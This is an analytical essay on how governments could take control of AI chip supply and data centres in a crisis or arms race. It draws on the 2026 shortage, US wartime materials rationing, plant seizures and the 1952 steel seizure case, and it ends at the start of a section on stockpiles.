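# Nationalising AI chips and computing power in a crisis or an arms race

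## AI chip supply and the ways a state can take control of it

State control of AI hardware means using government power to decide who makes AI chips, who receives them and who may use the data centres that run them. It ranges from buying a reserve of chips to nationalising a whole company. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute".

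Governments have often taken control of scarce industrial goods, mostly in wartime. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, and the US government became a large shareholder in Intel. Neither firm is a leading maker of AI chips. There are no more than ten leading makers, and in 2026 they could not meet demand.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists four American firms, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, as the leading designers of AI chips. Nvidia is far ahead of the others, and reported revenue of $107.6 billion from data-centre products alone in the quarter to late October 2026. None of the four owns a factory that could make its chips.

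Such a factory, called a fab, needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines. Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that this gives Europe great leverage over a supply chain in which it otherwise plays a modest part. *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026), from the German finance site onvista, reports that by October 2026 ASML's order book for 2028 was well filled and some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

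Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does almost all of the fabrication. It is a foundry, meaning that it makes chips to other firms' designs. It produces roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from a Washington security think tank. Its share of AI chips is higher still. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," an analyst told the AFP news agency in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). TSMC has begun to make chips in Arizona, though on an older process than the one its newest AI products use.

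The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all HBM, and according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* they also account for more than 90 per cent of DRAM. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of an AI chip's component cost between early 2024 and late 2025.

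Advanced packaging joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, with a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Intel sells a competing technique, EMIB-T. In July 2026 it was preparing to scale up EMIB-T for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

Assemblers, notably Taiwan's Foxconn, then build the packaged chips into servers. AMD's chief executive met Foxconn as well as TSMC when she went to Taipei in October 2026 to look for more supply, according to *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026), from the investor newsletter Money Morning. Shortages of small parts can delay this stage. In *Broadcom sounds the alarm as chip demand is pushing TSMC*, Jacobs writes that a Broadcom manager told reporters that lasers and printed circuit boards had run short.

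The servers end up in data centres. According to CNAS, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. Smaller companies, known as neoclouds, specialise in renting out AI computing power.

Production takes months even when nothing goes wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the processor dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaged about 8 weeks before. So even a government that gets priority at every stage would wait about four months for its first chip if production had to start from a bare wafer.

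A state can only direct chip suppliers over which it has authority. The US government has authority over Nvidia's order book and Micron's American plants, but not over the running of fabs in Taiwan or South Korea. American export controls do reach abroad, because they apply to American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world, as Bradford and colleagues explain. But these controls can only stop a foreign fab from supplying particular customers, and cannot make it supply the US government first.

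### The shortage of 2026

Electricity was the most common limit on new AI data centres in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS argues that the limit shifted to chips during 2026. After the pandemic, chipmakers had expanded to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, because customers had placed duplicate orders to make sure they got some chips. The chipmakers took heavy losses. TSMC and the big memory makers then spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. A new fab takes two to four years to build, so this lower spending limited chip output in 2026.

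The CNAS study describes a shortage of chips and of the capacity to make them. TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips (the number names a generation of the process, and smaller is newer) went from about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 to near or above 100 per cent by the end of the year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Customers have booked the 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and a planned fourth fab in Arizona sold out before construction began. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025. Perhaps the clearest sign of the shortage is that an hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier, though old computing hardware normally gets cheaper fast.

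The production step that limits the supply of AI chips has changed about once a year. On Epoch AI's reading of the data, it was packaging from late 2024 into early 2025 and memory during 2025. The evidence is that the four big chip designers consumed over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic, the processor dies, according to Epoch AI. They could still get more logic by outbidding smartphone makers, but there was hardly anyone left to outbid for HBM.

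That slack in logic is disappearing because nearly all the new AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process at once. *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (The Decoder, 2026) reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 12 per cent is compatible with these estimates, because it is for 2025 and covers all processes from 3 to 5 nanometres. Packaging has become less scarce. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) cites TrendForce figures in which TSMC's CoWoS shortfall was heading from about 20 per cent early in 2026 to about 10 per cent by the end of the year. But *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) still described CoWoS as tight in July, and packaging constraints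 reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

Memory and 3-nanometre logic are therefore the steps that limit chip supply, and it is hard to say which limits it more. Industry executives disagree. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, named his company's wafers as the bottleneck, while in March OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory. For a government, which is scarcer matters less than the fact that both are scarce, because if it took control of only one, it would soon be limited by the shortage of the other.

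Electricity is still a rival candidate for the main constraint. An essay from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes bottlenecks at every stage, down to grid connections, and warns that an American advantage in chips will erode without enough power. For 2026 the CNAS view looks better supported, because it rests on statements by many buyers and suppliers about their own constraints. But the main constraint varies by firm (Microsoft was still naming energy in late 2025), and a state that seized chips without the power to run them would gain very little.

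Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027. By October he said that the gap remained large, that customers kept raising their requests and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, as reported in 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. An extra 3-nanometre fab that TSMC announced the same day will start volume production only in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Other signs suggest the shortage could ease. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts that makers will raise DRAM capacity by half between 2026 and 2028, though the firm expects no gradual fall in prices for at least a year and a half. The consultancy Gartner, cited by onvista, expects 80 per cent of neoclouds to fail or find a buyer in the coming years. Repeated booms and busts in memory have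 cut the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. A government that bought into the industry at the height of this shortage could end up owning more capacity than the market needs.

Existing contracts make the shortage a matter for state power and not just money. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity stood at $390 billion in late October 2026, up from $119 billion six months before, and run to fiscal 2030 and beyond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). With so much output promised in advance, CNAS notes, extra capacity is sometimes unavailable at any price. A defence ministry that tries to buy late is then in the same position as any other late buyer, and only the law can move it ahead of customers with signed contracts.

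### New chips and chips already running

A government can target the flow of new chips or the installed base, meaning the chips already in use in data centres. How much each is worth depends on how fast the flow is growing.

CNAS puts the growth of AI compute production at more than threefold a year. Take it as exactly threefold, ignore chips that wear out, and call this year's output 1. Last year's was then 1/3, the year before's 1/9, and so on. The whole series adds up to 1.5, so two thirds of the installed base is less than a year old. Next year's output would be 3, which is twice everything now running. A government that seized every AI chip in the world today, and none of the new ones, would hold only a third of the total a year later. If production stopped tomorrow, it would hold all of it. (These are units of computing power. In numbers of chips the tilt is weaker, because newer chips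 are faster, and threefold growth may well not last.)

The legal powers a state needs depend on what it is trying to control. A few factories make new chips and a few companies sell them, so a government can direct the supply by telling these suppliers whom to serve first, how much to make and whom to refuse. It can also restrict exports. An American rule of January 2026 caps exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China at half of the chip's cumulative American sales, as Epoch AI notes. Sometimes supply shifts without a government order. When uncertainty over the rules held up H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to a newer chip for American buyers. Steering supply in these ways mostly hurts customers who are still waiting for delivery.

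Chips already installed in data centres have owners, tenants and running jobs, and they are of little use outside the building. Deloitte puts servers at about 60 per cent of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of the rest goes into the power and cooling that the servers need to run. A state that wants this capacity will therefore usually want to take over the data centre where it stands, including its staff, or demand computing time. This requires power over property in use and affects others with claims to it. For example, one planned campus in Ohio will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, with $105 billion of credit support from Nvidia. A takeover would affect the owner, Nvidia as guarantor, OpenAI as tenant and all of OpenAI's customers.

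A country without a chip industry can still control the chips installed in data centres on its soil. When the United States considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year, the talks focused on where the computing capacity would be located, who would operate it and what obligations would come with it, according to a CEPA essay. The answers would affect who could later take control of the chips.

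### Forms of control, from mildest to most intrusive

States already influence the chip trade without taking control of it. Bradford and colleagues list the standard tools as subsidies, export controls and limits on foreign investment. The forms of control below go further, because each gives the state either the goods themselves or some of the decisions an owner would normally make.

| Form | What the state gains | What the owner keeps |
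|---|---|---|
| Strategic stockpile | A reserve of goods to release in an emergency | Everything; the state is one more customer |
| Priority order | First place in the queue for the goods it orders | Payment, and all capacity that the order does not use up |
| Allocation | The decision on how much each user or use may have | The plant and its revenue, without a free choice of customers |
| Equity stake or golden share | A part of the profits and perhaps votes; with a golden share, a veto over named decisions | Daily management, and every decision outside the votes or the veto |
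| Imposed management | Power to direct or block what executives do | Title to the shares and a claim on the profits |
| Requisition | Possession or use of particular goods or facilities, often for a limited time | The rest of the business and, in American law, a right to just compensation |
| Full nationalisation | Ownership, and with it every later decision and profit | Compensation, where the law grants it |

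These methods are ranked by how much of the owner's decision-making power they transfer to the state. Ranking them by financial harm to the owner would give a different order, because a strict allocation can make a firm lose its best customers, while a government that buys non-voting shares may do the firm no harm. Duration doesn't follow the ranking either, since a requisition can end in a month but a shareholding has no set end date.

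The American version of the priority order is already law under the Defense Production Act. Allocation is less familiar, but it could increase the supply of AI chips without a new fab. According to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder, moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now meant for smartphones would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, while phone makers would get fewer chips. Each GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so allocating wafers alone would leave many processors without memory. The state would have to allocate DRAM too, and a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

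TSMC already rations its capacity instead of selling it to the highest bidder. It reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when they pay less, because it fears that AI demand may collapse. Under state allocation, officials rather than TSMC would decide which customers get priority.

Until new fabs open, every form of control in the table only changes who gets the existing output of chips. The think tanks that call chips a strategic resource seem well aware of this, and they recommend none of the seven forms. CNAS wants scarce chips put to their "highest-value use", but asks only for more public funding of researchers' computing, tighter controls on exports and smuggling, and closer work with allies. CEPA's essay compares compute to energy reserves and military production, then recommends faster energy permitting and better export controls. An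 argument for state control needs a further reason besides the strategic importance of chips.

### Losing supply and racing a rival

One reason for a state to take control of chips is a sudden loss of supply. A war, an embargo or an earthquake could shut the fabs, most obviously in Taiwan, and the state would then have weeks to act. Chips that had already left the fab would keep arriving for a while if the packaging lines still worked, and then the flow would stop. The emergency is temporary in principle, but a replacement fab takes two to four years to build, so it could outlast a government. The state's aim is to keep machines working for the armed forces, hospitals, banks and telephone networks, and to secure spare parts for them. Most of this does not depend on AI chips, so an emergency plan that covered only accelerators would fail to address most of the damage. In 2021 carmakers left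 vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each, and the shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion.

The other reason for a state to take control of chips is a race with a rival state. The pressure builds over months or years, and no obvious event ends it, so powers taken for a race are likely to stay. The state wants as much computing power as possible, much of it concentrated for training, and it wants the rival to have less. These aims are linked because chips are scarce. According to CNAS, every chip sold to China, even an older model, leaves one fewer for American firms, because older and newer chips draw on the same limited supply of wafers and memory. CEPA's essay argues that the right to allocate hundreds of thousands of frontier chips is more like military basing rights or nuclear cooperation than ordinary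 export licensing.

A government can also tolerate more damage to chip suppliers in an emergency, when getting chips this month matters more than investment in three years' time, than in an arms race, when that investment is most of what it needs. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60–64 billion. TSMC spends such sums because it expects to profit from them, so a state that confiscated the proceeds might gain a year's supply of chips at the expense of the next fab. Bradford and colleagues count commercial interests of this kind among the domestic constraints that make the technology "arms race" less likely to escalate out of control than talk of a chip war suggests.

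If chip supply were cut off, a government would have more reason to take control of the chips already installed, because no others would be available once the fabs stopped. In a long race, it would have more reason to control newly made chips, which will provide most of the next year's computing power. A government convinced that the race would be decided within months might still take installed chips, to assemble one very large project at once. A blockade during an AI race would give a government both motives for taking over the same data centres, but the two uses would conflict, since essential services need computing power spread across the country and a training run needs it in one place.

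## American mobilisation from 1942 to 1952: rationed metals, state-owned plants and seized mills

Steel, copper and aluminium in 1942 resembled wafers and high-bandwidth memory in 2026. They went into almost every important product, buyers wanted more than the mills could make, and new mills took a long time to build. The US government first ranked orders by priority, and when that failed it allocated quantities of metal. It also paid for and owned new factories, and took over existing ones when strikes threatened production. The largest of these takeovers, in 1952, led to a Supreme Court ruling that still limits what a president may seize.

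### How priority ratings broke down

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, about six weeks after Pearl Harbor. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, it replaced two earlier agencies and inherited their system of priority ratings. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the system was supposed to work. Each contract carried a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10. A manufacturer had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders, A-2 before A-3, and so on.

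A rating fixes the order in which a mill serves its customers but doesn't limit how much metal the customers at the front may ask for. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942), sent to the Senate that February, distinguished ratings from allocations, which do set quantities. But the government relied mainly on ratings for most of 1942.

Officials gave nearly every contract an A-1 rating because they could not then be blamed if the goods came late. Prime contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they did the same. As Landon-Lane and Rockoff put it, an A-1 rating became a mere "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 the authorities split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added still higher ratings. Donald Nelson, the former Sears executive who ran the new Board, might have stopped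 this inflation by vetting contracts, but he agreed that the Army and Navy could place orders without the Board's prior approval, perhaps because he lacked the staff to check so many. Nobody who handed out ratings had to check whether the mills could fill all the rated orders. By the summer of 1942 shortages were stopping some assembly lines, and in July the government had to cut back shipbuilding because it lacked steel plate and other materials.

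The Board's first replacement, the Production Requirements Plan, also failed. Each manufacturer reported its contracts and its stocks of raw materials, and the Board decided how much the firm could buy and with what rating. Contractors no longer rated raw materials themselves, but officials in Washington had to judge the needs of individual firms across a long list of materials, including many chemicals. The Board had too few staff and too little time to organise them, and some of them opposed the plan.

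Even honest officials struggled to find out how much metal anyone needed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* said in January 1943 that there was still no method for getting the necessary facts. Officials could ask the agencies, which had reason to exaggerate, or count the orders on the mills' books. Such counts overstate demand when buyers place duplicate orders, as chipmakers' customers did after the pandemic.

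### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, joined the Board in the autumn of 1942. Six weeks later, the news magazine Time reported, he had a new plan. His Controlled Materials Plan covered steel, copper and aluminium, in the forms and shapes that the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) listed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff set out its procedure, which comes down to five steps:

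1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department, the Navy or the Office of Civilian Supply, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed.
2. The Board compared the claims with the expected output of the mills and gave each agency a fixed quantity.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit that quantity and divided the metal among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor received an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, and passed it down to subcontractors with its orders until it reached a mill, which honoured it.
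5. The mills reported their shipments to the Board. Cheating was a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine or both.

Firms that sold small items to a wide range of customers got their allotments directly from the Board. The number of claimant agencies had grown from an initial seven to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

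An invented example shows how the two systems differ. Suppose the mills can make 100 tons of copper a month. The Army wants 60 tons for 60 tanks, at one ton each. The Navy wants 60 tons for 30 ships, at two tons each, and the civilian agency wants 30 tons for power lines. Together they want 150 tons.

If tanks are rated A-1, ships A-2 and power lines A-3, the mills supply all the copper for tanks, then 40 tons for ships, and none for power lines. These may be poor priorities, but someone has chosen them. If every order is rated A-1, the mills have no instruction about whom to serve first. In the worst case, they send every contractor two thirds of the copper ordered, and the country ends the month with 60 unfinished tanks and 30 unfinished ships. More likely, the contractors who ordered early or pressed hardest get all their copper and the rest get none.

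Under the quantity system the Board can also cut every claim by a third, giving the Army 40 tons, the Navy 40 and the civilian agency 20. This divides the same amount of metal in the same proportions as in the worst case above. But each agency knows its share before work starts, so it drops a third of its projects and finishes the rest. The Army completes 40 tanks and the Navy 20 ships.

The quantity system has its own weakness, which is that it rewards inflated claims. If the Navy claims 90 tons instead of 60, total claims rise to 180, and a proportional cut gives the Navy 50 tons, ten more than it would have got with an honest claim. Somebody therefore has to judge the claims. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's figures for the last quarter of 1943 show how far apart claims and supply were.

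| Metal | Agencies' claims | Expected supply | Granted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The Board granted more steel than it expected the mills to make, apparently to keep them under pressure, but the agencies passed on less than they received. The office that handled aluminium for aircraft seems to have kept what later writers called a "double set of books", overstating its needs and not cutting its programme when the Board gave it less. The office took two quarters to bring its claims into line with production.

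The plan was less ambitious than the one it replaced. It rationed three materials and let agencies choose their contractors and contractors choose their subcontractors. Its designers hoped that rationing a few metals would control everything else, because an agency that had to build fewer tanks would also need less rubber, glass and labour. The same idea could work for AI hardware, where a state might ration wafers and high-bandwidth memory and leave circuit boards and cooling equipment to the market. But the United States would have less control over wafers than it had over metals, because the mills were under American law and most of the wafers come from Taiwan.

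Other controls continued alongside the plan's allotments. *General Priorities Program*, a volume of the official history of the atomic bomb project, lists priority ratings, production schedules and overriding directives. The government brought the plan back during the Korean War, *Time* reported, to allot steel, copper and aluminium for defence production, and civilian producers got whatever was left.

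### Did rationing by quantity win the production war?

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with America's success in war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway made the most influential case for this in 1951, pointing out that output of finished munitions nearly doubled between 1942, without the plan, and 1943, with it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, mainly on the basis of monthly data. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. By then munitions production had reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that net war output, adjusted for inefficiency in the new industries, rose only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

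They also ran statistical tests for changes in the growth of each type of munitions. For most types, growth picked up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan was in operation. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, as orders fell off. So the metals were no longer very scarce by the time the ration tickets became compulsory, which would explain why the agencies left some of their allotments unused.

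This seems to refute Janeway's claim, at least as he made it. It is weaker evidence against the modest claim that the plan reduced waste. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, labour productivity rose about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat that rise as an upper limit on what the plan could have added, and attribute most of it to long production runs. The plan may also have prevented a later collapse, but they reply that a factory already running at full speed can normally keep going if orders keep coming. That reply is somewhat incomplete, since a running factory still needs steel deliveries, although the steel mills had spare capacity by then.

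The plan's delay matters at least as much as its design. The Board announced the plan in November 1942 and took eight months to make it compulsory. Eberstadt's surviving files on the plan are almost entirely about hiring, because few people who knew the metals trade would move to Washington. Nelson fired Eberstadt in February 1943, before his plan had allocated any metal. A government that wanted to ration AI chips in an emergency would need people who understand wafer schedules and memory contracts, and it would have to hire them from the firms it was about to ration.

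Landon-Lane and Rockoff prefer to compare the mobilisation with the California gold rush. Washington paid good prices for munitions, which attracted firms and workers. Corporate profits after tax rose about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. The government also financed many of the factories.

### Factories that the state owned and companies ran

Much of this money went through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the government's lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Congress had empowered that agency in 1940 to create subsidiaries that would obtain strategic materials and build munitions plants (Reconstruction Finance Corporation, 1941). The Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories and kept title to them, and private companies operated them.

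This arrangement protected firms from the risk of building for a wartime peak and owning a useless factory once the war ended. Critics had accused Alcoa, then a near-monopolist in aluminium, of expanding too slowly in the late 1930s. Once the Defense Plant Corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. TSMC is cautious about expanding today because of much the same risk. A state that owned a new fab would bear the loss if demand for AI chips fell.

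Time's *For Sale* put the programme at about 1,000 plants, including the giant aircraft factory at Willow Run, at a cost of some $6.8 billion. According to the policy journal American Affairs, the corporation's investments accounted for 96 per cent of American synthetic rubber production, 90 per cent of magnesium, 71 per cent of aircraft and aircraft engines and 58 per cent of aluminium smelting and refining. At the end of the war the corporation owned between 10 and 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. Very little of this was nationalisation in the usual sense, because most of the factories had no previous owner.

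Public money also changed competition in the aluminium industry. Time's *More Aluminum* reported in 1941 that the government would put $250 million into new plants, which Alcoa, Reynolds Metals and Bohn would operate. The government had already financed two plants for Reynolds to run in competition with Alcoa.

Rubber is the closer parallel with chips, because the United States depended on a distant region for it. According to a second article in American Affairs, more than 95 per cent of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, and a single tank needed a ton of rubber. The government and its contractors built 51 plants, and output of synthetic rubber rose from 230 tons in 1941 to more than a million tons in 1945. This is the strongest example of a state creating a missing supply in the middle of a war, but it took years and not everything went well. *Synthetic Rubber*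 (Solo, 1958), a study for the Senate, examined the programme's shortcomings so that later government technology programmes might avoid them.

The US government was able to build a rubber industry because American companies could run the plants. Today it could pay for an advanced chip fab but might not find a company to run it. TSMC or Intel might agree to run a state-owned fab, but neither could open one in the few months when a sudden shortage would do most of its damage.

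Selling the plants was slower than building them. During the war, the corporation's executives told a Senate committee that they couldn't sell anything, because the military might need any plant again the next day. Several plants that had been "surplus" a month earlier were already going back into war production. The Senate's *Investigation of the National Defense Program* argued that most of the war plants could later make peacetime goods, and that the synthetic rubber plants could do so without being converted.

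Yet the government still owned the rubber plants when Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, more than a decade after Pearl Harbor had led it to take charge of the industry. Time reported that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation sent him a 73-page plan for selling the plants, which then made nearly two thirds of the rubber that Americans used. A law passed that year gave the job of selling them to a commission, which had to consult the attorney general about which kind of sale would best foster "a free competitive synthetic rubber industry", according to the text on Justia.

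### Seizing plants to keep them running

The government also seized privately owned factories. The consultancy WestExec counts more than four dozen seizures during labour disputes in the Second World War, most of them at firms that made war materials. The government usually acted to prevent or end a strike, or to enforce a labour ruling that the employer had rejected. Officials wanted the plants to keep making what they already made.

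The legal basis for seizures became firmer as the war went on. Roosevelt carried out twelve before June 1943. Justice Felix Frankfurter later found that existing law authorised three of them and that six more came after Congress had declared war. He found that the other three, all between June and December 1941, had neither a statute nor a declaration of war to support them. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, better known as the Smith–Connally Act, which let the president take immediate possession of plants and mines once he made certain findings of fact. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* attributes the Act to some 1,200 strikes since December 1941.

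A seizure changed little on the factory floor. In one order, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let the managers continue their work "to the maximum degree possible". In another, he had the army run the plants on the terms of employment already in force. The government had few people who could run a factory, but it hardly needed them because the managers and workers stayed. The new controller of a data centre would likewise depend on its existing engineers, at least for the first months.

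The most disputed seizure was that of Montgomery Ward, a Chicago mail-order company that had refused an order from the National War Labor Board to recognise a union. On 26 April 1944 about 30 armed soldiers marched into its headquarters, as the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* recounts. According to the legal site Lawfare, the company's lawyers argued that its business had little to do with the war and that the Act did not cover it. But the Seventh Circuit upheld the seizure in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), noting that the company had filed 35,466 applications under the wartime priority system, in which it said that it needed the goods for the war effort. A cloud company that claims defence priority for its chips today might be giving the government similar evidence to justify a seizure.

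Frankfurter wrote that Congress had granted seizure powers at least 16 times since 1916, always for a limited period or a defined emergency. One limit required the government to return a plant within sixty days of its regaining productive efficiency. The wartime power to seize plants ended on 31 December 1946, and the power to keep operating plants already seized ended in June 1947.

### The steel seizure of 1952

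In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and their union failed to agree on a new contract. Neither federal mediation nor a report by the Wage Stabilization Board settled the dispute, and the union called a national strike to begin just after midnight on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

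FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (2024) reprints the order and the judges' opinions. The order closely followed the wartime pattern. The companies' presidents became operating managers for the United States, the firms could go on paying dividends, and Sawyer had to return each mill once national defence no longer required him to hold it and its future operation seemed secure. Truman had no statute authorising the seizure and relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

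The companies sued. A district court blocked the seizure on 30 April, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May. It ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to take property must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised this seizure. The Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act of 1950 did allow seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either act. It called the procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had also voted down a proposal to let presidents seize strike-bound plants.

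The majority agreed on the result more than on the reasons. Only Black and Justice William Douglas insisted that a president always needs specific authority to seize private property, as Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, an encyclopedia entry, points out. The best-known opinion is Justice Robert Jackson's, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about the subject:

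- If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. Whoever challenges a seizure of this kind has a heavy burden of proof.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome then depends more on events than on legal theory.
- If the act conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold the act only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

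Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already set out ways to obtain supplies for the government and to handle major strikes, and Truman had used none of them. Jackson also distrusted the argument from necessity, as he suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". That worry applies with some force to an AI race, because such a race has no obvious starting date and the government itself would judge how far ahead the rival was.

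### Which seizure laws are left

The Defense Production Act, one of the two statutes that Black mentioned, lost its seizure power in 1953, when Congress let the requisition title expire, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The seizure power in the other, the Selective Service Act, is still in the US Code. It allows the president to place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and to take over the plant if its owner refuses or fails to deliver. Another surviving provision, with roots in the National Defense Act of 1916, allows similar orders and seizures in time of war or when war is imminent.

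These laws fit factories much better than data centres. If Micron refused a valid military order for memory from one of its American plants, the president could probably seize the plant with Congress's authority, which is Jackson's strongest category of presidential power. A data centre sells computing time, so it makes no articles or materials in the ordinary sense. The government could argue for a wider reading, but the laws were written for munitions.

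Without a statute, a president who seized data centres for a national AI project would be in one of Jackson's two weaker categories, and lawyers would disagree about which. The companies would argue that Congress let the general requisition power expire in 1953 because it does not want presidents to have it. The government would answer that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding its use. The government has the better argument, and I think most readers of Frankfurter's opinion would agree, because that opinion rested on a clear vote by Congress to refuse the power. Congress could settle the question by passing a new seizure law, which Black's opinion clearly allows.

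### What the government owes for a temporary seizure

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, even briefly. Douglas wrote in the steel case that a permanent taking would amount to nationalisation, and that a seizure of a week or a month would not, but that the government must still pay for it. He concluded that only Congress can authorise a taking, because only Congress can raise the money.

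Douglas relied on two earlier cases. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the army had taken over a warehouse full of car parts for about a year, while the company's own lease on it had several years left. The government wanted to pay the long-term lease rate. The Supreme Court held that it owed the price of a short let from a sitting tenant, which could reflect the tenant's cost of moving out. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had seized a coal mine during a labour dispute in 1943 and left its managers in place. The Court rejected the government's argument that it had not really taken anything, and the government had to cover a loss of about $2,200 from a pay increase it had imposed.

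The General Motors rule could make a big difference to the compensation owed for AI hardware. Suppose the government takes 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. Using invented prices, it would owe $86 million at a long-contract rate of $2 per chip-hour and $130 million at a short-rental rate of $3. A tenant whose training run stops may have a claim to part of the money, but American courts have generally refused to compensate for lost business as such. An AI developer could therefore lose a product launch and recover only the value of its computing time.

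In 1952 the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that the steel companies needed no injunction, because they could sue for full compensation afterwards if the seizure was illegal. Justice Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for property that officials had taken unlawfully. The Court also found that the damage from government operation of a going business would be hard or even impossible to measure. For these reasons it let the companies stop the seizure immediately. The owner of a seized data centre would probably ask a court for an injunction on the first day.

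## Strategic stockpiles, and whether AI chips can be stockpiled

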